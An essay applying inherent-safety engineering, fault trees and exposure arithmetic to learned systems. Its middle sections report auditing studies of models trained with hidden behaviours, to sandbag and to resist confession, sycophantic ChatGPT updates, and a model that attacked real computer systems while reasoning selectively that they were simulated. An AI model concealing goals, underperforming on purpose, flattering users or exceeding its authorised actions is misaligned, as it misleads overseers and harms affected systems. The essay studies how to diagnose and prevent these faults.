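# Designing out classes of failure in learned systems when the specific cause cannot be found

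## Hazards, triggers and classes of failure

Engineers can stop an accident from happening again by finding and fixing its cause, or by removing something the accident needed to happen. A fire, for example, needs both a spark and fuel. After a storeroom fire, an investigator may spend months on the wiring and the heater without finding the source of the spark. Moving the solvent drums out takes an afternoon, and afterwards no spark in that room can start a solvent fire, whatever produces it. Chemical and aeronautical engineers have used the second approach for decades. It is attracting interest again for machine-learning systems because their faults are hard to find.

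An example from gas purification illustrates the main terms. Trevor Kletz's *Inherently Safer Plants* describes plants that purify helium by passing it over a bed of carbon cooled to −196 °C by liquid nitrogen. The impurities stick to the carbon. If the helium contains more oxygen than nitrogen, the carbon takes up the oxygen first, and carbon loaded with oxygen can explode. Silica gel removes impurities less efficiently, but it does not burn, so replacing the carbon with it makes this explosion impossible.

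A *hazard* is a state of a system from which harm can follow if circumstances are unfavourable, such as a carbon bed full of oxygen. The bed may stay in that state for a long time without incident. A *trigger* is the event or fault that turns the hazard into an accident on one occasion, perhaps a static discharge or a knock on the vessel. A *shared condition* is one that must be present for a given kind of harm to occur, whatever the trigger. In the purifier, it is the presence of combustible material in the bed. All the failures that need the same shared condition form a *class of failure*. A *design rule* is a requirement on how people build or use a system that removes or reduces a shared condition, such as a ban on combustible material in the bed. *Diagnosis* means identifying the specific cause of a failure well enough to predict when it would recur. An engineer who switches to silica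 gel after an explosion applies a design rule without diagnosing the explosion, although she does need to know that carbon burns in oxygen.

Safety engineers do not use these words uniformly, as Ladkin (1998) notes, citing the system-safety researcher Nancy Leveson. *Hazard* causes the most confusion. Chemical engineers often use it to mean a property of a material or of the conditions of its use. *Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) follows that convention, under which the flammability of gasoline is a hazard even in a sealed can. Defining a hazard as a state works better for software, which has no material properties like flammability but can be in a dangerous state, such as when it is driving a robot arm at speed with a person in reach.

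Engineers can diagnose a failure correctly and still leave in place the condition shared by its whole class. The immediate cause of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger was a failed O-ring, a seal between two sections of a booster rocket. Engineers improved the seal, but Kletz asked whether the booster had to be built in sections, since a booster without joints has no joint seals to fail.

### Inherently safe design

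Kletz's question belongs to the engineering tradition of *inherently safe design*, which means leaving a hazard out of a system instead of guarding against it. Many engineers prefer the term "inherently safer" because no design leaves out every hazard.

The practice is old, but its name dates from the late 1970s. In 1974 a chemical plant at Flixborough in England leaked hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, and the vapour cloud exploded. Plants of this type held large stocks of such liquids under pressure because each pass through the reactor converted little of the raw material, and most of it had to be recycled. Kletz, who worked for the chemical company ICI, responded with a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012) dates the lecture to 1977, while Hendershot dates the first statement of the idea to 1978.

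Until then, according to Kletz, the usual procedure was to identify a plant's hazards and add protective equipment to control them. He wanted designers first to try using less of the dangerous material, using a safer material, using the same material in a less dangerous form, or doing without the dangerous equipment altogether. Ten years after Flixborough, methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, leaked from a plant at Bhopal in India. The plant made it only as an intermediate for another product, and storing it was convenient but not essential. Chemical Processing's *Trevor Kletz and Inherent Safety* estimates that without storage the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe, compared with a hundred tons from a tank. This is a trade magazine's estimate made in hindsight, but the comparison holds whatever set off the leak. After Bhopal, many companies drastically reduced their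 stocks of such intermediates.

Sometimes a redesign also removes the need for instruments. Nuclear Engineering International describes a reactor for making nitroglycerine in which the material spends 2 minutes instead of 120, so a blast wall of reasonable size is enough to protect the operator. If the flow of acid into this reactor falls, the flow of glycerine physically has to fall too, so the reactor doesn't need a flow controller, which might break or go without maintenance.

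Kletz cautioned that inherently safer designs are "not a recipe for absolute and complete safety", and Hendershot adds that a design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Refrigerators illustrate this. Early machines ran on ammonia, light hydrocarbons or sulphur dioxide, which are variously toxic, flammable and corrosive. In the 1930s manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons to eliminate those hazards. Scientists later discovered that chlorofluorocarbons could damage the environment, and manufacturers had to start phasing them out. Some home refrigerators now run on isobutane, which is flammable, but they contain as little as 120 grams of it.

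### Dangers without a probability

In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) sorted 24 principles from the literature into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) give examples of each in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*. Keeping hydrogen out of an airship is an example of inherently safe design. A safety reserve is strength beyond what the expected load requires. Safe fail means the system stays safe when it stops working, as with an electrical fuse or the dead man's switch that halts a train. Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core design, such as audits, training and posted warnings.

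Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, argues that reducing risk is only part of what these are all for. He relies on decision theory's distinction between *risk* and *uncertainty*. A decision is made under risk when the probabilities of the outcomes are known, as at a roulette table, and under uncertainty when they are unknown or known too imprecisely. Under uncertainty, the possible outcomes are sometimes unknown too.

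Safety factors illustrate Hansson's point. An engineer who builds a bridge with a safety factor of 2 designs it to bear twice the greatest load expected. According to standard accounts of structural mechanics, the extra strength compensates for higher loads than expected, worse materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Engineers can often describe the first two with probability distributions, though they have little data on extreme values. The other three are mistakes in the theory or in its use. Hansson finds it hard to see how a calculation could include a correction for the chance that it is wrong.

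Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, and an analysis estimating that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved. He holds that a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be mistaken and the result would then be disastrous. But any calculation may be mistaken, so the same reasoning seems to support any precaution at any price, and Hansson gives no rule for when to stop.

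Hansson applies the argument in detail to safety factors and chains of independent barriers, but not to elimination. In an encyclopedia entry, *Safety Engineering*, he claims more broadly that engineers take many safety measures against unknown sources of failure. The argument extends easily to elimination. An airship without hydrogen cannot have a hydrogen fire, so nobody has to estimate the chance that lightning, static or a careless smoker will start one. But eliminating a hazard by substitution replaces uncertainty about triggers with uncertainty about the substitute. Chlorofluorocarbons, for example, replaced toxic and flammable refrigerants but were later found to damage the ozone layer.

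### Why elimination comes first

Safety engineers commonly rank their options in this order: eliminate the hazard, replace it with something milder, guard against it, warn people about it, and train them to cope with it. Hendershot sorts the same options into four categories and illustrates them with a lawn mower. The inherent option is to use a string trimmer, which cuts grass without a blade. The passive option is the mower's deck, which keeps hands and feet away from the blade just by being there. The active option is a dead man's switch, which disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle. The procedural options are training and steel-toed shoes.

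One reason for the order is that the protections differ in how many things must work in an emergency. A sprinkler must detect the fire, and its valve must open. Fire insulation doesn't need to be switched on, but Kletz observes that it can fall off, or that a maintenance crew can remove it and not put it back. A wall of non-flammable material has neither weakness. Even a very good control system has some probability of failure, as *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* points out, and a plant that controls many hazards has many chances of such a failure.

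The other reason, which matters more when the cause of a failure is unknown, is that measures further down the list generally require more knowledge of how the accident will unfold. A high-level switch on a storage tank helps if the accident begins with overfilling. An operator who has learned to shut off the feeds when a reactor passes 75 °C is prepared for overheating and little else. Someone had to foresee each of those sequences. To decide to remove the tank's contents, a designer needs to know only that they are dangerous, not how they might leak.

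Hendershot says the order holds "usually (but not always)", and air bags are an exception. Early ones sometimes seriously injured or killed small people in collisions that would otherwise have done them little harm. Letting owners disarm the bag eliminated that hazard, but left occupants worse off in a serious crash. Designers eventually did better by making the bags less energetic. The order can also be hard to follow in practice. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, even passive safeguards restrict the designer's freedom and are not always feasible. European guidance quoted in Engineers Ireland's *Can inherent safety eliminate process safety hazards by design* puts inherent safety first only "when feasible".

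Elimination's place at the top of the list does not guarantee that anyone will choose it. Kletz describes Higee, a compact rotating distillation machine that can halve the capital cost of distillation equipment. Few companies installed it. Operating managers distrusted rotating machinery, and project engineers saw no reason to risk new technology when distillation was a small part of a project's total cost.

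### Landing gear and flaps

The same reasoning applies when the trigger is a slip of the hand. During the Second World War, the American psychologist Alphonse Chapanis interviewed pilots who had crashed B-17 and B-25 bombers. According to UX Magazine's *Pilot Error, Chapanis and the Shape of Things to Come*, he found that the cockpits had two identical toggle switches side by side for the landing gear and the flaps, the hinged wing surfaces that a pilot extends for landing. A tired pilot who meant to move the flaps could retract the wheels.

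After the Second World War, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, who worked for the US Army Air Forces, analysed 460 accounts of errors with aircraft controls. In about half of them, the pilot had operated the wrong control. The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022) quotes Fitts and Jones as saying that practically all pilots sometimes made such errors, "regardless of experience or skill", and that better design and placement of the controls could substantially reduce them.

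TIME's *Right Pew, Wrong Church* gives an example. A Pan American Constellation had landed at Shannon and was taxiing to the terminal when the pilot called for flaps up. The copilot, who had flown many hours in the DC-4, pulled the lever beside his seat. The Constellation has its landing-gear lever where the DC-4 has its flap lever, so the wheels came up and the aircraft dropped seven feet onto the runway.

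Habit is a good explanation for the slip here, but another pilot might have made it because of exhaustion, distraction or darkness. All of these slips depend on a pair of controls that a pilot can mistake for each other. In most later aircraft, the gear handle is shaped like a wheel and the flap handle is a long flat bar like the flap itself, so a pilot can tell them apart by touch. This change guards against all of these slips, and nobody has to establish which kind occurred.

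Fitts and Jones predicted that better controls would reduce pilot errors, but they did not count errors before and after a change. Popular versions of the story go further and present a complete cure. A pilot can still pull a wheel-shaped handle by mistake, so giving the handles different shapes reduces the shared condition without removing it. Fixed landing gear would remove it, but no airline would accept the added drag.

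The psychologists still had to investigate a good deal to remove a class of failure. Chapanis interviewed pilots who had crashed, and Fitts and Jones went through hundreds of reports. They were looking for what the errors had in common rather than diagnosing each one, and once they had found it, they could leave the individual slips unexplained.

### Learned systems

A *learned system* is one whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data, not from rules written by a programmer. The image classifier in a self-driving car is one, and so is the language model behind a chatbot. Varshney and Alemzadeh set out the simplest version. A developer collects $m$ examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a correct answer $y_i$, and chooses a loss function $L$ that measures how far a prediction lies from the correct answer. Training then searches a large family of functions for the function $h$ that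 makes the average loss on the examples as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

The developer picks the examples, the family of functions and the loss. Nobody writes $h$.

A low average on the examples does not guarantee a low average elsewhere. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that the inputs a system meets in use may come from a different distribution, which the developer may be unable to know. This is uncertainty in Hansson's sense, and minimising the average does not remove it. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) found that conventional engineering safety standards do not apply directly to the design of learning algorithms, and that the relevant industrial standards suggest limiting the domain in which critical machine-learning functions operate. Kletz would recognise this kind of design rule, since it can keep a function away from dangerous situations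 without anyone having to explain why the function fails in them.

It is less clear whether removing a class of failure can replace diagnosis or only add to it. In the cockpit it replaced the diagnosis of individual slips, but only after investigators had understood the pattern. It is also unclear what justifies imposing a burdensome rule when nobody has confirmed the trigger, as regulators had to decide about explosions in aircraft fuel tanks. Nor is it clear where the method stops working. An engineer can open a helium purifier and see whether the bed contains carbon or silica gel, but in a learned system the shared condition may be a disposition that training produced, with no separate part to inspect or remove.

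## Why faults in learned systems resist diagnosis

The "cause" of a model's failure can mean the input that triggered it, the training that taught the model to respond that way, or the internal computation that produced the response. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) links similar elements in a chain. Gaps in the training data or weaknesses in the architecture leave the trained model with insufficiencies, which lead to errors when certain inputs trigger them.

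An engineer who knows which input triggers a fault can predict when the model will fail again. If she knows what in the training caused the fault, she can say whether the next model is likely to have it too. If she understands the computation that produces it, she might predict failures on inputs that nobody has tried. She can know any one of these things without knowing the others.

A failure of OLMo 2 7B, an openly published language model, can illustrate all of them. The model sometimes complies with a harmful request when the prompt also contains a distractor, which is extra text added to the request. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes an attempt to trace this behaviour to its source.

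### Varying the input

To find which part of a prompt causes a failure, an investigator changes one feature at a time and reruns the model. Here she would delete the distractor, swap it for another, or attach it to a different request. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a single rerun proves little. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* sampled 100 responses to each of 120 prompts. The distractor is responsible if the failure rate falls when she removes it alone, and rises when she adds it to requests the model refuses without it.

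Finding the input feature that triggers a failure is usually the easiest part of diagnosis, but the feature may be one that a person wouldn't think to vary. Image classifiers, for example, can fail because of changes too small to see. Knowing that irrelevant details trigger a failure also doesn't explain why they do.

### Tracing a failure to its training

The obvious way to test whether a training example contributed to a failure is to remove it, retrain the model and look again. If $r(D)$ is the failure rate of a model trained on the dataset $D$, the influence of an example $z$ is

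$$r(D) - r(D \setminus \{z\})$$

For OLMo 2, the suspect data were 378,341 pairs of responses, each with one response marked as better. Computing the influence of every pair would require retraining the model 378,341 times. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) calls this kind of calculation infeasible for large language models. It can also mislead, because if a thousand examples teach the same habit, removing any one of them changes almost nothing.

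*Data attribution* methods estimate the influence without retraining. Gradient methods, for instance, calculate how a small training step on each example would shift the model towards or away from the bad response. On rented hardware, ranking all the OLMo pairs cost about $320 with a gradient method and $30 with a method that uses the model's internal activations.

A ranking is only a hypothesis, and testing it requires changing the suspect data and retraining the model. The OLMo researchers could do this because the model's developer publishes its training data, software and intermediate versions, which they say no other recent, competitive model family offers. For large models, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), retraining is too expensive to serve as a check, so the field has no reliable way to tell whether its methods are improving. That paper tested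 existing methods on artificial datasets where the right answer was known, and their performance fell consistently as repetition and distracting material increased. Text collected from the internet has plenty of both, so the methods may work poorly on it.

### Reading the computation

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out which internal computations produce a model's behaviour. Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. An investigator records the activations on inputs where the model fails and on similar inputs where it doesn't. Because the individual numbers rarely mean much to a person, she uses a tool such as a *sparse autoencoder* to break them down into features that people can label. She then looks for features that are active mainly in the failures.

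A feature may be active during a failure without causing it. To confirm that it is the cause, an investigator has to suppress the feature to check whether the failure stops, and add it to a harmless case to check whether the failure starts. If the rest of the model's behaviour also changes, the investigator has found something broader than the fault.

### Underspecification

There may be no part of a failing model that differs meaningfully from its counterpart in a sound one. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of why. In the paper's terms, a training process is *underspecified* if it could return many different predictors that perform about equally well on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The ordinary test score therefore cannot distinguish these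 predictors. Which one training returns depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that fixes details like the model's starting weights.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated one. Two copies gave different answers, on average, for 51% of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

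A larger classifier, trained beforehand on about 300 million images, was more accurate on all these tests but still showed the effect. The standard deviation among its copies was 1.9 points on low-contrast images, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a medical model. They trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, again varying only the random starting point of the last stage of training. The copies' accuracy varied more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. The set from the new camera had only 287 images, but a statistical test indicated that its size was unlikely to explain the difference.

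Some failures do come from an identifiable defect in the data. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training images, so any model that scored as well as possible on those images would have to use them. An engineer can find and remove the marks.

The retinal model is harder to diagnose. A copy that does badly with the new camera has the same training data, code and architecture as a copy that does well, and the only identifiable difference is the random starting point. The starting point isn't a defect, since another one would produce another arbitrary predictor from the set that the training allows, with its own weaknesses. The model failed because nothing in the training ruled out the bad predictors, and an investigator can't find a missing constraint by taking the model apart.

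Underspecification also complicates the search for the training data responsible for a fault. If retraining on identical data changes the failure rate, a single retraining without the suspect examples cannot show that those examples contributed. Researchers have to average over several runs, which multiplies the compute required. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports that correcting for this variation between runs substantially reduces the compute needed for a standard check of attribution methods, by an amount that depends on how noisy the training is.

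### Searching for planted faults

Researchers can plant faults in models to measure how well auditors find them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models in total.

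The auditor was an AI agent running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It could question a model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and one correct guess could make the run a success. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each set of tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and the best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format.

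Interpretability tools did less well. On the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, with some exceptions. In one set of runs, the auditor found a hidden bias against AI regulation once in 16 attempts without the tool and 8 times with it, because the tool surfaced features related to AI governance and criticism of government. But with two of the tools that only generate prompts, the auditor found the same bias 15 times out of 16.

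Often the auditor had the evidence but failed to use it. For a model that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have made the connection. Sheshadri and colleagues found that how a tool is packaged for an agent matters as much as the technique behind it, though they think this may become less true as agents improve.

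In other respects, the test was easier than diagnosing a real fault. Narrow extra training of this kind can leave traces that are easy to read, so faults that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find. The auditor also only had to name the behaviour, not what in the training had produced it, so even a success fell well short of a diagnosis.

Human auditors have struggled too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which one team looked for models trained to underperform deliberately on tests. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the team could not identify these models from inputs and outputs alone. Several methods, including sparse autoencoders, showed promise afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models were underperforming. With ten models and one team, the contest was too small to estimate a detection rate.

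### What developers have found

Developers have better access to their own models than any outside auditor, and they sometimes find a convincing cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175%. OpenAI found that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of all other responses.

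They then compared training outputs that contained the words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned the creatures. Mentions also rose during training without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion as with them. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and had the same habit.

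Several kinds of evidence point to the same reward, which also explains where the habit was concentrated. The account would be even stronger if OpenAI had trained two otherwise identical models, one with the reward and one without. The investigators also had an unusual advantage because they could find the fault by searching for a word.

Excessive agreement with users, known as *sycophancy*, has no such marker. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Later that week, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes, each of which had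 looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

This is plausible, but OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and did not report retraining the model with each change left out in turn. Returning to the previous version removed all the changes at once, which showed that something in the update was responsible but not which part. It also ended the problem for users before anyone had settled on a cause.

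Anthropic had less success diagnosing a failure of its model Claude Mythos 5. During a misconfigured security test, the model attacked real computer systems while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that they were simulated. Anthropic at first accepted that reasoning as the explanation, but later concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing. It looked for the origin of this *biased reasoning* by all three routes.

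Investigators reran the model from points partway through the test and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to the model's actions, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it. Interpretability methods gave weak evidence that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. The training records contained examples of biased reasoning, but these did not become more common as training went on, so the training tasks did not seem to reward it directly. Anthropic found no definitive root cause, but adding more training tasks aimed at good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

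### Repair without diagnosis

If extra training can reduce a fault that nobody has explained, developers might skip the explanation. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an AI agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some failures to refuse harmful requests, with little human involvement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) then tested the idea on ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy, deception, made-up facts, privacy violations and power seeking.

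For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. An agent would propose a training method, apply it for about half an hour on one processor, receive a score and try again, for up to 48 hours. The score came from three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark $b$, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect result the training had covered:

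$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that improves from 0.58 to 0.79 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on each benchmark, so it is zero if the model fails to improve on even one.

According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the share of the gap closed ranged from 26% to 96%, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and did better than the untrained baseline in almost all of the open-ended simulated conversations.

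None of this required anyone to establish why a particular model failed. The agents did start from a survey of published research, including work on why such failures arise, and some of their methods drew on it. For example, to counter requests disguised to get past a model's refusals, they edited the internal direction associated with refusing, which earlier interpretability research had identified. So they knew a good deal about these failures in general, much as Chapanis knew about cockpit controls without knowing what each pilot had been thinking.

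The repairs lowered scores on a test of following instructions for all ten models, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities, but with their sample sizes, the check could detect only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. They did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

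The approach also works only if someone knows about the failure and can measure it. In April 2025 OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, so an automated researcher working from that process would have had no sycophancy score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a worse outcome, in which automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, and developers could become confident in an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues reply that their benchmarks, fixed in advance, leave less room for such errors than open-ended human judgement does, which is a fair answer for the failures the benchmarks measure.

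The repairs worked beyond the tested cases, but not necessarily across a whole class of failure. The improvement generalised only when the agents worked with several benchmarks rather than one, and Chen and colleagues had chosen each unseen benchmark to involve the same mechanism as those used in training. They treat making false statements under pressure and making them on instruction as different mechanisms, and note that a fix for one may not work for the other. For power seeking, the unseen test was more games from the same collection. To claim that a repair covers deception as a class, a developer would have to show that every route to a deceptive statement passes through whatever the training changed, which benchmark scores can't establish.

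## How removing a shared condition works without knowing the trigger

Safety engineers use a *fault tree* to map the ways an accident could happen. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) explains how to build one. An analyst puts a single unwanted event at the top and identifies its possible direct causes. She then does the same for each cause until she reaches events that she can't or needn't break down further, such as a relay sticking. She joins causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough to produce the event above, and with an AND gate if all of them are needed.

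Take the solvent fire in the storeroom again. Suppose the analyst can think of three sources of a spark, which are a fault in the wiring ($t_1$), a fault in the heater ($t_2$) and static electricity ($t_3$). If $S$ stands for the presence of solvent, a solvent fire $F$ occurs when

$$F = S \text{ and } (t_1 \text{ or } t_2 \text{ or } t_3)$$

Three combinations can cause the fire: solvent with a wiring fault, solvent with a heater fault, and solvent with static. Each is a *minimal cut set*, a combination of events that is enough to cause the accident, but only if all of them are present. Repairing the heater eliminates one of these combinations, while moving the solvent drums eliminates all three because solvent is in every cut set.

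The same tree also shows how to prevent the fire. Stamatelatos and colleagues use the term *minimal path set*, or "minimal prevention set", for a smallest group of events whose absence guarantees that the accident won't happen. The storeroom has two such sets, one containing only the solvent and the other containing all three sparks. If somebody later discovers a fourth source of sparks, the engineer who relied on stopping sparks has to stop that one too, while the engineer who moved the drums doesn't have to change anything.

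Fault trees usually leave things out. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that the faults in a tree "are not exhaustive" and include only those the analyst considers realistic. So we know from chemistry, not from the tree, that an undiscovered spark would also need solvent. If an analyst has only noticed that a condition appears in every cut set she has listed, the next accident may happen without it. She needs a separate reason to think that the harm can't occur without the condition.

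Moving the drums prevents every solvent fire, but cardboard boxes can still burn. An analyst can always make a condition common to every accident by defining "accident" narrowly enough, but a rule that removes the condition then prevents fewer kinds of harm.

A shared condition can also be a circumstance in which a system operates. The handbook's example is a rubber seal that loses its resilience only below a critical temperature. Operators can prevent that failure by not running the machine in the cold. If they can't avoid the cold entirely, the benefit depends on how much of the time the machine still runs in it.

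### Exposure and coverage

Let $e$ be the *exposure*, the share of operating time in which the shared condition is present. Let $L$ be the total rate of triggers, counting every event that would cause an accident if it happened while the condition was present. If triggers occur at the same rate whether or not the condition is present, then

$$\text{accident rate} = eL$$

Suppose the condition is present 20% of the time ($e = 0.2$) and triggers occur 10 times per million hours ($L = 10$). The system then has 2 accidents per million hours.

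Investigators can reduce $L$ by finding and fixing triggers. Let $c$ be the *coverage*, the share of the total trigger rate that comes from those triggers. The accident rate becomes $e(1-c)L$. If $c = 0.5$, the accident rate falls from 2 to 1.

Designers can reduce $e$ instead. If a rule cuts exposure by a fraction $r$, the accident rate becomes $e(1-r)L$. With $r = 0.95$, the condition is present 1% of the time instead of 20%, and the rate falls to 0.1 accidents per million hours. Doing both gives $e(1-r)(1-c)L$, or 0.05 accidents per million hours.

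The rule does better here only because 0.95 is larger than 0.5. Since $r$ and $c$ are interchangeable in the formulas, investigators who covered 95% of the trigger rate would do just as well. This is sometimes possible. Stamatelatos and colleagues note that often only 10% to 20% of the basic events in a tree contribute significantly to the probability of the accident. If one faulty part accounts for most of the triggers, replacing it may be the best option.

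Coverage is hard to measure because it is the rate of the triggers found divided by the rate of all triggers, including those nobody has found. Investigators who have fixed three faults can't tell from those faults whether they have covered 90% of the trigger rate or 9%. Exposure is easier to measure. The owner of the storeroom can count the days on which it contains solvent, before and after the rule, without knowing what might cause a spark.

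Investigators could instead wait to see whether accidents become less frequent, but this takes a long time when accidents are already rare. At 2 accidents per million hours, a repair that did nothing would still be followed by a million accident-free hours about 14% of the time. Aviation regulators had to work with estimates of both quantities when they considered a rule for fuel tanks.

The example also suggests that diagnosis is worth less once a rule is in place. Finding half of the triggers prevents 1 accident per million hours without the rule and 0.05 with it, so someone paying for an investigation might reasonably lose interest. But the remaining 0.05 depends on the rule continuing to hold. If exposure returns to 20%, the unfixed triggers will cause accidents at their earlier rate.

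### When triggers depend on the condition

Multiplying $e$ by $L$ is safe only if triggers are no more common when the condition is present than when it is absent. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn more generally that if one event in an AND gate changes the chance of another, the analyst has to use the chance of the second event given the first.

A rule can run into this problem even if the original estimate was sound, because it tends to remove the easy part of the exposure first. Suppose the storeroom's owner removes the solvent except on days when mechanics need it for their work, which are also the days when people use power tools in the room. Exposure falls by 95%, from 0.2 to 0.01. But if sparks are five times as frequent on the remaining days, the accident rate is $0.01 \times 50 = 0.5$ per million hours, not 0.1. The rule has prevented 75% of the accidents, which is still more than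 the repairs did, but a good deal less than the cut in exposure suggests.

An adversary makes this much worse. Suppose a building's back door used to be unlocked 20% of the time and is now unlocked 1% of the time. If a burglar can see whether the door is locked, he waits until it isn't, so the change only delays him. If he can't see, he can try the handle at random moments, and he now needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of getting in, instead of 14. That many attempts is a serious obstacle for a burglar on foot, but a very small one for someone attacking a computer with a program that makes thousands of attempts an hour.

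So a 95% cut may protect very well against accidents but poorly against attacks. To stop an attacker, designers have to remove the condition completely, or else ensure that failed attempts use up the attacker's resources or are easy to notice. Attackers can also adapt to the defence itself, which is a particular problem for language-model agents.

### Four tests for a design rule

A rule has to meet four requirements if it is to work without a diagnosis:

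1. The condition lies on every path to the harm. This is what allows the rule to block triggers that nobody has listed, and it needs support from something other than the list.
2. People can state the condition, and check for it, without referring to the internal fault. "No solvent in this room" passes. "No solvent near a defective heater" doesn't, because applying it would require knowing which heaters are defective.
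3. The system stays useful without the condition. Any machine becomes safe in one sense if its owner never switches it on, and $r$ is then exactly 1.
4. Removal brings no comparable new hazard. In the example above, the rule prevents 1.9 accidents per million hours, so a substitute that causes 1.9 equally bad accidents of another kind cancels the benefit.

It is hard to find a condition that lies on every path to the failure and that the system can do without. The easiest way to be sure that a condition lies on every path is to choose a very broad one, such as the machine being switched on, but the system usually can't do without a broad condition. Most of the skill is in finding a narrower one that all the paths still share.

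Engineers who satisfy all four tests still have to maintain the result, because somebody may put the drums back. The refrigerants that replaced ammonia also show that a new hazard may take decades to appear, so a designer can apply the last test only to hazards known at the time.

These tests came from physical examples, where the condition is often visible. Software is harder because its faults can depend on the order and timing of events that leave no trace. Two cases show how the approach works in software.

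### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Only eleven machines were in use, five in the United States and six in Canada.

To produce X-rays, the machine fired electrons at a target. A filter then evened out the X-rays but absorbed most of them, so the electron beam had to be about 100 times as strong as for electron treatment. In that mode, the machine used magnets to spread the beam. A turntable rotated the equipment for each mode into place. It also had a third position, with a mirror and a light, which the operator used to aim the machine while the beam was off.

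The danger was a strong beam with the wrong equipment in front of it. A normal dose was around 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), but one patient received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000.

The older Therac-20 had independent electrical circuits and mechanical *interlocks*, devices that prevent a machine from running in an unsafe state. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied more on software. Its 1983 fault tree analysis of the new machine's safety explicitly excluded programming errors. The analysis gave the event "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of $4 \times 10^{-9}$, but Leveson and Turner found no justification for this number in the report.

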